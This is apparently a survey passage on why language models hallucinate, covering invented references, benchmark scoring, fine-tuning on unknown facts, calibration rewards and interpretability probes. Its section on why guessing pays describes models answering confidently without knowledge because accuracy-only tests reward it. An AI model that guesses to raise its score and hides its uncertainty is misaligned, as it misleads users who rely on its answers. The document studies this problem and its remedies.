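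Invented references are harder to explain. A published article usually appears in several places, such as indexes, CVs and the reference lists of other articles, so few references should be one-offs. Yet models are notorious for making them up. In a revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the network itself, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. This is plausible, since the same weights also store a vast number of other facts. If so, a fact can appear several times in training and still come out wrong, and the theorem about one-off facts gives no rate for such errors.

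Outsiders can't count how often a fact appears in the training text of most commercial models, so they have to use fame as a stand-in. One test of this kind uses questions about films sorted by popularity, and another comes from a study of scientists.

### When the model has the facts but answers wrongly

Hu, Tong and colleagues tested whether models fail because they lack a fact or because a more familiar association overrides it, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026). They took pairs of very similar scientists from Wikipedia and had Gemini write a description that fitted both, plus one detail that ruled out one of them. In their illustrative example, a physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", and the model has to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein.

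Hu and colleagues tested four models, since replaced, at two reasoning settings each. The models answered 2,925 questions without search tools. In one condition they saw only the description and the two names, and in the other they also saw both scientists' profiles. Each model separately answered two short check questions about the decisive detail, one for each scientist.

| Model and reasoning setting | Wrong with names only | Wrong with profiles | Wrong when both checks were right | Share of names-only errors with both checks right |
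|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, on | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 6.3% | 53% |

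In six of the eight settings, more than half of the wrong choices of scientist came after the model had answered both checks correctly, and at most 5.5% came after it had failed both. Missing knowledge still mattered, because every model made far more mistakes when it had failed at least one check. A correct answer to a check is also limited evidence of knowledge, since the model may not answer correctly every time. Gemini's low error rates may be misleading because Gemini helped write the questions.

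Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a theoretical model in which a prompt activates two competing associations. The one that was more common in pre-training determines the answer, even if the prompt rules it out. Their proof assumes that nothing in the prompt changes the balance between the two, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. This assumption can't be true of most of their questions, because the language models usually chose correctly. Hu and colleagues present the assumption as a simplification and acknowledge that they could not measure how common any association was in the training text.

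In their tests, all eight settings had fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that a model picks the better-known name. Fame was measured by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. GPT-5.2 at its high setting, for example, was wrong on 8.2% of the questions where the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% of the others. A likely reason is that the decisive detail rules out the wrong scientist, and a model has more information about a famous person to check it against.

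Error rates were also lower in all eight settings when at least one of the two scientists was in the top 1% for fame. GPT-5.2's error rate at the high setting was 5.1% on those questions and 10.9% on the rest, and DeepSeek's without reasoning was 27.8% compared with 38.4%. This supports a link between rarity and error, although the top 1% may differ from other scientists in ways other than fame.

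Models can also follow a familiar association to a wrong answer even when the prompt contains all the information they need. Hu and colleagues mention a user who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Of 500 everyday questions of this kind, Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek without reasoning 36.4%.

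### Why guessing pays

A model that lacks a fact could decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages this. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A model whose answer has a chance p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

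This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds t, which is one-half for the net score in AA-Omniscience. If t is zero, a wrong answer carries no penalty, so answering is better than declining whenever the answer has any chance of being right.

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 birthdays and can give 800 of them correctly. If it declines to answer the rest, its accuracy is 80% and its net score is 80. If it gives random dates for the other 200, it will get about half an extra answer right on average, which raises its accuracy to 80.05% but lowers its net score to 60.

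The incentive to guess is much greater when a model has partial knowledge. If it could narrow down the composers of 200 films it was unsure about to four equally likely names each, guessing would raise its accuracy from 80% to 85%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, would still fall from 80 to 70, because each guess has only a 25% chance of being right.

Two OpenAI models from 2025 show the same conflict on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is more accurate, but its net score (right minus wrong) is −51, compared with −4 for the newer model. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts the newer model ahead.

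Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers choose models and training methods by scores on such tests and so end up with models that guess.

The 2026 version of the paper tests a simple remedy on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. The model answers each question twice, compares the answers, and declines if they disagree. This reduced wrong answers for all four models tested, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, and GPT-5's from 49% to 42%. With one point deducted per error, however, Gemini's score rose from 43 to 52 and GPT-5's from 5 to 28.

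Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. With the penalty stated, the remedy improved the scores of all four models even when the penalty was zero. But in that condition the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining, so the comparison doesn't test the same procedure throughout. Kalai and colleagues also note that ordinary users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so tests without a stated penalty are closer to normal use in that respect.

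The experiment shows that a useful remedy for hallucination can lower a model's accuracy score, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers trying to raise such scores. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and it released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though that model was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

### Are false answers inevitable?

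Some researchers hold that no language model can be free of hallucinations. Their main evidence is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues, which *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises. Its central step is a diagonal argument. If we number all possible models and all possible questions, we can imagine a world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is wrong at least once in that world.

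The proof holds however the model is trained or prompted. It counts every reply other than the right answer as a failure, including a refusal to answer. But one error among infinitely many questions could be too rare to matter. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes that position, as its title indicates.

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning those that have only gone through pre-training. Their counterexample is a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a fixed list of questions and answers or with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala had likewise warned against reading their own result as proof that hallucinations are inevitable, despite their paper's title.

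The counterexample is valid, but such a program would be of little use as a chat model. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) addresses the harder problem of how many questions a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly if it never answers falsely. If a model must always answer and has no information about a person's birthday, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, however its developers trained it.

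Other critics blame the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current chat models. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) contends that transformers produce coherent text but have no mechanism for checking it against evidence. It contrasts this with the view of Kalai and colleagues, which treats hallucination as an engineering problem that better incentives could solve. The statistical results apply to any architecture, so they neither show nor rule out that transformers are especially prone to error. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two views, arguing that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some errors, and that scoring that rewards guesses adds more.

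A model that can decline questions still has to identify which ones to decline. OpenAI argues that this can be easier for a small model, since one with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The four models in the 2026 experiment did this poorly. With the penalty stated in each question and no second answer to compare, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was three or nine points, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

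## What instruction tuning does to a model's factual accuracy

People or stronger models write the example answers for instruction tuning without information on exactly which facts the model learned in pre-training, so some answers will state facts it didn't learn. Such examples are a tiny part of all training, but they may still do harm because they reward the model for giving definite answers without the facts to support them.

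### Learning to answer regardless

In a 2023 lecture, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that behaviour cloning, or training a model to reproduce example answers, teaches it a simple procedure for retrieving facts from its weights. He argued that the model learns the wrong procedure when an example answer doesn't match what the weights contain.

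Wee and Baghdadi (2024) explain in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* that the mismatch between the facts a model has stored and those known to the person writing its training examples can run in either direction. If the model has stored the name of the US president, an example with that name as the answer teaches it to retrieve the fact. If it hasn't stored which state Joe Biden once represented in the Senate, an example that gives the state teaches it to name a state without having the fact. But if the person writing the examples doesn't know who succeeded Biden and writes "I don't know", a model that has stored the name learns to withhold it.

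The hypothesis predicts that tuning will make a model guess more often when it lacks the answer. The best-known experiment on the subject, however, was mainly about models getting worse at questions they could already answer, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, worked with PaLM 2, a Google model that Google has since replaced. They took short closed-book questions built from Wikipedia, such as which country a town is in, and put each one to the model many times before any tuning. Each time, they placed a different handful of solved examples in front of the question. This let them sort the facts into four groups:

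- highly known, if the model's most probable answer was right every time
- maybe known, if it was right only some of the time
- weakly known, if it was never right, but answers picked with some randomness occasionally were
- unknown, if the model never produced the right answer at all

They then tuned copies of the model on equally sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions.

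The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Early in training, it had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown examples did little harm. With longer training the model learned them too, and its accuracy on the test questions fell. The relation was roughly linear, so each further batch of unknown facts the model learned reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

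Stopping training early is therefore an easy way to protect accuracy, though the model then learns few of the new facts. Removing the unknown examples also works. However, copies tuned only on highly known facts did worse overall than copies tuned on facts the model recalled less reliably, presumably because the latter were trained to retrieve such facts.

The experiment tested one model on short factual questions and did not test preference training. It also could not show why new facts harm accuracy. The model might have learned to guess, as Schulman's argument implies, or the new facts might have interfered with facts it had already learned.

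### A made-up town in Greece

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three small open models, the largest with 8 billion weights. Most of their published figures are for the smallest, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. They tuned it on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on highly known facts left out of the tuning set. A wrong answer on this test means that tuning made the model fail on a fact it knew before.

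Accuracy on the left-out facts peaked at 93% within the first pass or two through the tuning data, while the model was learning the question-and-answer format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model took in the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues tuned the model only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the loss came from the new facts rather than from tuning itself.

They compared three explanations for why training on unknown facts damages a model's accuracy. If the model had learned to answer without regard to what it knows, all unknown facts should do equal damage. If it had run out of capacity to store facts, the damage should depend on the number of new facts. If new facts interfere with similar facts the model already knows, the damage should depend on how closely the new names resemble familiar ones.

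To separate these, they invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, which was assigned to Greece. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Learning a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real locations by 39 points. After learning that Bergadena was in Greece, for example, it might place Milan there too. Learning places with random identifiers lowered its accuracy by between 0 and 4 points at every scale tested.

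Kaplan and colleagues also replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of an identifier. Before tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 places in each version of the test.

| Kind of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real locations |
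|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model's stored facts as a single memory in which each place has a direction and points to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for every other place in proportion to how far its direction overlaps with Bergadena's. Milan overlaps a good deal, so "Greece" may overtake "Italy". In a simplified version of the theory,

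chance of forgetting a fact ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

Here m is the margin by which the right answer led before tuning, η is the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. The function g falls as its argument rises, so the model first loses facts that had a small margin, and many new facts similar to an old one do more damage than a few.

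The theory gives the right order for the four kinds of name but fails if the measured similarities go directly into the formula. A million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 would make S at least 200,000. For 10,000 realistic names, S can't exceed 10,000, because no overlap is greater than 1. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they caused far less. The similarity scores probably include something that all names have in common, which the formula would have to leave out. Kaplan and colleagues call the theory qualitative and claim only that it predicts orderings.

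The experiment is strong evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, at least in small models. Kaplan and colleagues also conclude that a purely behavioural explanation is hard to reconcile with the results, since identifiers and realistic names were equally new to the model. That conclusion holds for the facts they tested, which the model had already learned. Schulman's argument is about questions whose answers the model lacks. The tests didn't measure how often the model answered those anyway, so they don't rule out that a model could have both problems.

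The damage from tuning on new facts extends beyond simple questions. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues built a controlled set of biographies to study both direct questions and tasks that require reasoning from the facts. They found that introducing new facts through one task during tuning also affected other tasks.

### Two ways to protect old facts

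One way to teach a model how to answer without teaching it new facts is to freeze part of the network during tuning. These models alternate attention layers, which carry information between words, with feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. Kaplan and colleagues tuned one kind of layer and left the other unchanged.

| Weights that tuning could change | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts used in tuning | Accuracy on known facts left out |
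|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When only the attention layers were tuned, the model learned the format but almost none of the new facts. Its accuracy on the known facts used in tuning was a few points lower.

The other remedy, self-distillation, is for developers who do want to add facts. They first tune the model for one pass on known facts and keep a frozen copy. As they continue with the full data, they penalise the model whenever its probabilities for the next token move away from the copy's:

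total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × distance from the copy's probabilities

The weight λ, set to 1 in the main experiment, controls how much drift training allows. The model can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but it is penalised for unrelated changes in its output. It learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary tuning, within 1.5 points, while accuracy on the left-out facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15. Kaplan and colleagues also tried several methods that penalise changes in the model's weights, but all of them left accuracy between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

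Real instruction data contains fewer bare facts, so tuning on it should reduce factual accuracy less. Kaplan and colleagues also tuned the 1.5-billion-weight model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of requests and answers. After ordinary tuning, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level. Accuracy ended 3.1 points above the starting level with self-distillation and 4.3 points above it with attention-only tuning.

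When a larger model then judged the quality of the answers, it preferred the self-distilled model's 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary tuning, 47.2% for attention-only tuning and 38.8% for the model before tuning. Self-distillation therefore protected the facts without visibly lowering answer quality. But the experiment doesn't show whether either remedy would work as well on a model hundreds of times larger that still has to go through preference training.

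### A small model with a bigger model's answers

Developers often tune small models on answers written by large ones, and those answers very likely include facts the small model doesn't know. Wee and Baghdadi tested the effect of this mismatch with two LLaMA models from 2023, now long out of date, one with 7 billion weights and one with 13 billion. They asked both models trivia questions and built a training set from each model's answers, keeping the correct ones and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then tuned one copy of the smaller model on each set and tested both copies on 17,524 new questions.

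The larger model had more factual knowledge, so its set contained answers that the smaller one lacked. Tuning on that set produced 125% more wrong answers on average across five training lengths (range 44% to 234%). It also produced 11% more right answers. The last two columns below give the net score (right minus wrong), calculated from the published counts.

| Passes through the tuning data | Wrong, tuned on own answers | Wrong, tuned on larger model's answers | Net score, own answers | Net score, larger model's answers |
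|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 675 | 1,168 | 37.3 | 41.2 |
| 2 | 1,072 | 1,546 | 33.9 | 36.3 |
| 3 | 704 | 1,459 | 38.0 | 34.4 |
| 4 | 643 | 2,150 | 36.4 | 32.7 |
| 5 | 426 | 1,134 | 35.3 | 36.2 |

With a penalty of one point per error, tuning the small model on the larger model's answers gave a better result than tuning it on its own in three of the five cases, so the larger model's answers didn't clearly make it worse overall. They made it answer more often, which added both right and wrong answers. A developer who penalized errors more heavily would still prefer to tune the small model on its own answers.

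Wee and Baghdadi regard the rise in wrong answers as confirming the hypothesis, but it also fits a simpler explanation that they mention. The larger model's training set contained fewer examples of "I don't know", and a model trained on fewer refusals may refuse less often regardless of which facts it has learned. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to keep the number of refusals the same and change only which questions they are paired with.

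### Specialist models on scientific subjects

Companies that want a dependable assistant for one field often tune a general model on texts from that field. The experiments on unknown facts suggest that this could make the assistant less dependable, since specialist texts contain many facts that a general model lacks. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, tested the practice with SciFactCheck, a set of 2,500 prompts.

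The prompts cover 500 concepts in each of five fields: engineering, the life sciences, the physical sciences and mathematics, the social and behavioural sciences, and the arts and humanities. Most concepts come from review articles with more than 100 citations, but those in the humanities come from an encyclopedia of philosophy. For each concept, a model had to write a factual paragraph of about 200 words without looking anything up, then list references to support it.

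Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested eighteen models. Seven were open models that their developers had tuned on scientific material, and the researchers compared each with the general model it came from. The others included two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar. The underlying models date from 2023 to 2025, and the largest open ones have 70 billion weights.

The test looks for three types of error:

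- Unverifiable claims have no support in a trusted source. An adapted version of FActScore checked every model's claims against the review article, and VeriScore checked those of eight models against the web.
- Overclaims state something too broadly or too firmly. No tool measures this directly, so the researchers used one program that rates how certain the wording sounds, from 1 to 6, and separately recorded the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens.
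- False attributions are references to publications that don't exist. A program looked up each title in Crossref, a large register of scholarly publications.

As a group, the specialist models did worse than the general ones on all three measures. The median share of claims that the review article supported was 63% for specialist models and 67% for general ones, and the median VeriScores were 0.60 and 0.65. The specialist models also assigned lower probabilities to their own words but used slightly firmer phrasing. Abu Ahmad and colleagues infer that tuning on scientific papers teaches a model their assertive style without improving its knowledge.

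The differences are small, though with 2,500 prompts per model they easily reach statistical significance. Wording was 0.03 points firmer on a scale from 1 to 6, which no reader would notice. The log-probabilities correspond to a typical per-token probability of about 86% for the specialist models and 88% for the general ones. These probabilities also reflect choices between synonyms, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less confident about the facts.

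The individual pairs vary much more than the averages suggest. Each cell in the table below lists the general model's figure first, then the specialist model's. The citation score runs from 0 to 1.

| Specialist model | Supported by the review article | Confidence in its own words | Firmness of wording | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar 8B | 65% → 63% | lower | no clear change | 0.40 → 0.33 |
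| SciLitLLM 7B | 65% → 60% | lower | less firm | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| SciLitLLM 14B | 67% → 60% | higher | less firm | 0.32 → 0.28 |
| S1-Base 8B | 67% → 61% | lower | firmer | 0.27 → 0.16 |
| S1-Base 32B | 66% → 61% | higher | firmer | 0.37 → 0.23 |
| SciTulu 7B | 63% → 63% | lower | firmer | 0.06 → 0.01 |
| SciTulu 70B | 66% → 66% | higher | firmer | 0.30 → 0.18 |

After tuning, only S1-Base 8B and SciTulu 7B had both lower internal confidence and firmer wording. SciLitLLM 14B showed the reverse. The often-quoted contrast between lower internal confidence and firmer wording therefore holds for the group average, but tuning did not usually produce it in individual models.

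Support for the claims fell in five of the pairs and hardly changed in the two SciTulu pairs. When VeriScore checked claims against the web, OpenScholar had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.62 for its general counterpart. Abu Ahmad and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenScholar being designed for use with retrieved papers.

Reference scores fell in every pair, but the score depends on how many real references a model gives, up to five, as well as on the share of its references that exist. A model that gave one real reference and invented none would score 0.33. SciTulu 7B averaged only 0.2 references per prompt, partly because it often repeated the two sample references in its instructions, which didn't count. Part of the decline therefore comes from specialist models listing fewer references, whether or not they also invented more of them.

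### When experts checked the checkers

Abu Ahmad and colleagues asked two people with a degree in each field to judge 958 claims written by GPT-4o-mini and Sonar. They measured each program's agreement with the judges using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The FActScore version scored 0.05, barely better than chance on these claims. VeriScore scored 0.27, which may be too high because the judges had seen the same search results as the program.

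The judges didn't agree well with each other either. Their kappa was 0.30 for whether a claim was true and 0.29 for whether it was precise enough to check. One pair disagreed about the claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" coatings for medical implants, without specifying what the coatings are superior to. Agreement on truth was highest in the life sciences, at 0.57, and close to chance in the arts and humanities. The web evidence may have been part of the problem in the humanities, where VeriScore used Facebook more often than any other site.

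This weakens the finding that specialist models make more unsupported claims, because that finding relies mostly on the FActScore version. The reference checker was more reliable, agreeing with a person on 90% of 115 references. The drop in citation scores is therefore the study's best-supported result, even if it has more than one cause.

The study also can't isolate tuning as the cause. SciTulu's developers tuned it on about 70,000 scientific examples mixed with general ones, while S1-Base first went through further pre-training on 170 million papers. The seven specialist models were no more accurate than the general ones they came from, and often less so, but the results don't rule out that better-chosen scientific data would improve accuracy.

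### Reciting new facts and using them

Losing some general knowledge might be acceptable if tuning reliably taught a model the facts of its field. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using the documentation of a software product called Lamini. They tuned the smallest chat version of Llama 2 on 1,260 questions and answers. Meta released that model in 2023, so the results are about an old system.

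On test questions that closely resembled the tuning data, the tuned model got about 82% right. Porwal and colleagues then chose 39 names of functions and parameters that the model was unlikely to have met in pre-training. They tested these in four increasingly difficult stages, and only names that passed one stage went on to the next.

| Stage | Names with a guessable meaning (23) | Other names (16) |
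|---|---|---|
| Describe what it does | 20 | 3 |
| Name it when given the description | 9 | 0 |
| Pick it out from similar names | 1 | 0 |
| Compare it with a similar function in other software | 0 | 0 |

A name like "add_data" reveals its purpose, so the model could describe it without having learned anything. The third stage removes that help by adding four invented alternatives that sound equally suitable. The model picked the right name in one of nine cases, which is no better than guessing among five options.

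The tuning changed only about 1% of the weights over four passes through a small dataset. Kaplan and colleagues got models to learn invented facts perfectly with more thorough training, but their models only had to repeat each fact in the form in which they had learned it. A tuned model can answer the questions in its training set and still be unable to use the same facts when asked in another way.

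### Medical examples that contradict the model

In medicine, the evidence suggests that the choice of tuning examples matters more than their number. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection*, compared tuning three open chat models on 49,000 medical questions and answers with tuning them on 5,000 selected ones.

To select examples, the researchers asked the untuned model each question ten times and measured conflict in two ways. The first measure was the share of replies that a separate program judged to agree with the reference answer. When asked where in the kidney about 20% of potassium is reabsorbed, Llama 3 sometimes named the proximal tubule and sometimes the distal tubule, but none of the five printed replies gave the reference answer, the loop of Henle. That example has high conflict. The second measure, which needs no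 reference answer, was how much the ten replies differed from one another. The researchers kept examples with little conflict on both measures and also filtered them for quality and variety.

The published averages combine accuracy on four sets of medical exam questions with a score for how closely a model's wording matches reference answers from the same collection as the tuning data. Tuning on all 49,000 examples slightly lowered Llama 3's average, from 47.4 to 47.0, and raised the averages of both Qwen models by more than 1.5 points. Leaving out the wording score changes the results, so the figures below give the average accuracy on the four exam sets alone, calculated from the published results.

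| Model | Before medical tuning | All 49,000 examples | 5,000 random examples | 5,000 with little conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.9% | 63.2% | 64.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.1% | 66.8% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.6% | 72.9% | 73.2% | 74.2% |

Tuning on all the examples made all three models slightly worse at the exams. The Qwen models' apparent gains came entirely from learning to phrase answers like those in the tuning data. Tuning on only the selected examples improved all three models, by about a point. Zhong and colleagues also report that their selection improved results on a test of medical hallucination by up to 9.86 points.

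This agrees well with the finding that examples do least harm when the model already knows the facts in them. If developers keep only such examples, the model may get better at using its medical knowledge, but it won't learn about a drug that regulators approved after its pre-training ended.

### Rewards in place of examples

Schulman proposed fixing this with reinforcement learning. Training on example answers uses the same answers whatever the model knows, but a reward can depend on whether the model's own answer is right. His scheme gives the highest reward to confident right answers and the lowest to confident wrong ones, with hedged answers and admissions of ignorance in between. A model trained this way could learn to answer only when it is sure enough.

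In ordinary preference training, raters reward the answer they like better. A rater who has never heard of a film can't tell whether the composer's name is right, and may well prefer a definite name to "I'm not sure". In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the models that stand in for human raters tend to give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, whatever their quality. Correcting for this bias during training improved calibration without much loss elsewhere.

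The results described earlier for finished models are mixed. GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, but InstructGPT stuck to a supplied text better than GPT-3 did. Calibration is different from faithfulness to a document, so preference training could easily damage one while improving the other.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a model for reaching the right final answer to a mathematics or programming problem after writing out its working. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, which encourages guessing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they should decline or query, such as those with missing information or no known answer. Training for reasoning made models worse at this by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

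OpenAI reported a related pattern in its April 2025 *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. On PersonQA, a test of facts about public figures, o3 had an accuracy of 59% and, by OpenAI's measure, a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims, both right and wrong. Both are reasoning models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. OpenAI has since replaced them.

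*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), however, found that reasoning can help. The study asked models to state how sure they were of each answer, and compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. This needn't conflict with *AbstentionBench*, because a model that correctly reports being 30% sure of an answer when asked can still give that answer without any warning when nobody asks how sure it is.

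The form of the reward seems to matter a good deal. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, with every answer. They set

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it then comes to p². The model therefore gains by being right more often and also by being honest about its chances. The usual reward pays p on average whatever confidence the model states, so it gives no reason to state it accurately. Damani and colleagues found that training with the usual reward made calibration worse, while their version improved it with no loss of accuracy.

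Later evidence suggests that reasoning also helps models retrieve what they know. Kaplan and colleagues cite two 2026 papers, *Thinking to Recall* and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, as finding that reasoning can sometimes help a model state facts it knows but otherwise fails to state. In the July 2026 test with pairs of similar scientists, a higher reasoning setting reduced errors for every model except Gemini. That test varied how much a finished model reasoned, not its training. It also required models to choose one of two names, so it doesn't show whether they would otherwise have declined to answer.

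Training for reasoning doesn't determine how often a model declines to answer, either. The two OpenAI models compared earlier on SimpleQA are both reasoning models, but o4-mini almost never declined, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions.

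## How a model registers that it does not know something

A chat model's computation must differ between a question it declines and one it answers, and researchers who have the model's weights can record the computation and look for that difference. They have found signals of whether a model recognises a name, and others that predict whether its answer will be false. It is much less clear that a model with such a signal knows its answer is wrong.

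### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called a hidden state. Each layer updates this list. The feed-forward layers also contain neurons, units that each produce one number. These numbers are unlabeled, so researchers need tools to interpret them.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. They ask the model many questions, record its hidden state for each answer and mark the answers true or false. They then choose weights w for the numbers x in the hidden state so that

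estimated chance of a false answer = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

comes out high for false answers and low for true ones. Here b is a constant, and σ turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. The model itself doesn't change.

Studies often measure a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

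A probe finds only what researchers train it to find. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rebuilds each hidden state from a small selection of "features", which it picks from a list much longer than the hidden state. Its training minimises

(error in the rebuilt hidden state)² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term preserves the information and the second keeps the selection small, with λ setting the balance. Because few features are active at once, each often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a city. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts in which it is active. They can also strengthen or weaken it, by adding its direction to the hidden state or subtracting it, to test whether it affects the model's output, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show.

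In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) directly compared the hidden states of three Llama 2 models, now long replaced, when given a question followed by either a right or a wrong answer. For a question about what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds, the wrong answer was that watermelons grow in their stomachs. On average, the right answer changed the hidden state more than the wrong one did. The gap was smaller in the chat-tuned model than in the untuned model of the same size, which Duan and colleagues took as a sign of overconfidence. But the models were given answers from a test set, so the result doesn't show what happens inside a model when it produces a false answer itself.

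### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They used films, songs, cities and basketball players, and worked mainly with two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the rest.

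For each feature, the researchers calculated a score for each of the four types of name by subtracting the share of unknown names that activated the feature from the share of known names that did. They picked the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so it had to work for films as well as for the other three. They picked a feature for unknown names in the same way. The known-name feature was active on the film *12 Angry Men*, and the unknown-name feature was active on "20 Angry Men", which doesn't exist. The same two features distinguished the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from an invented "Turquoise Submarine".

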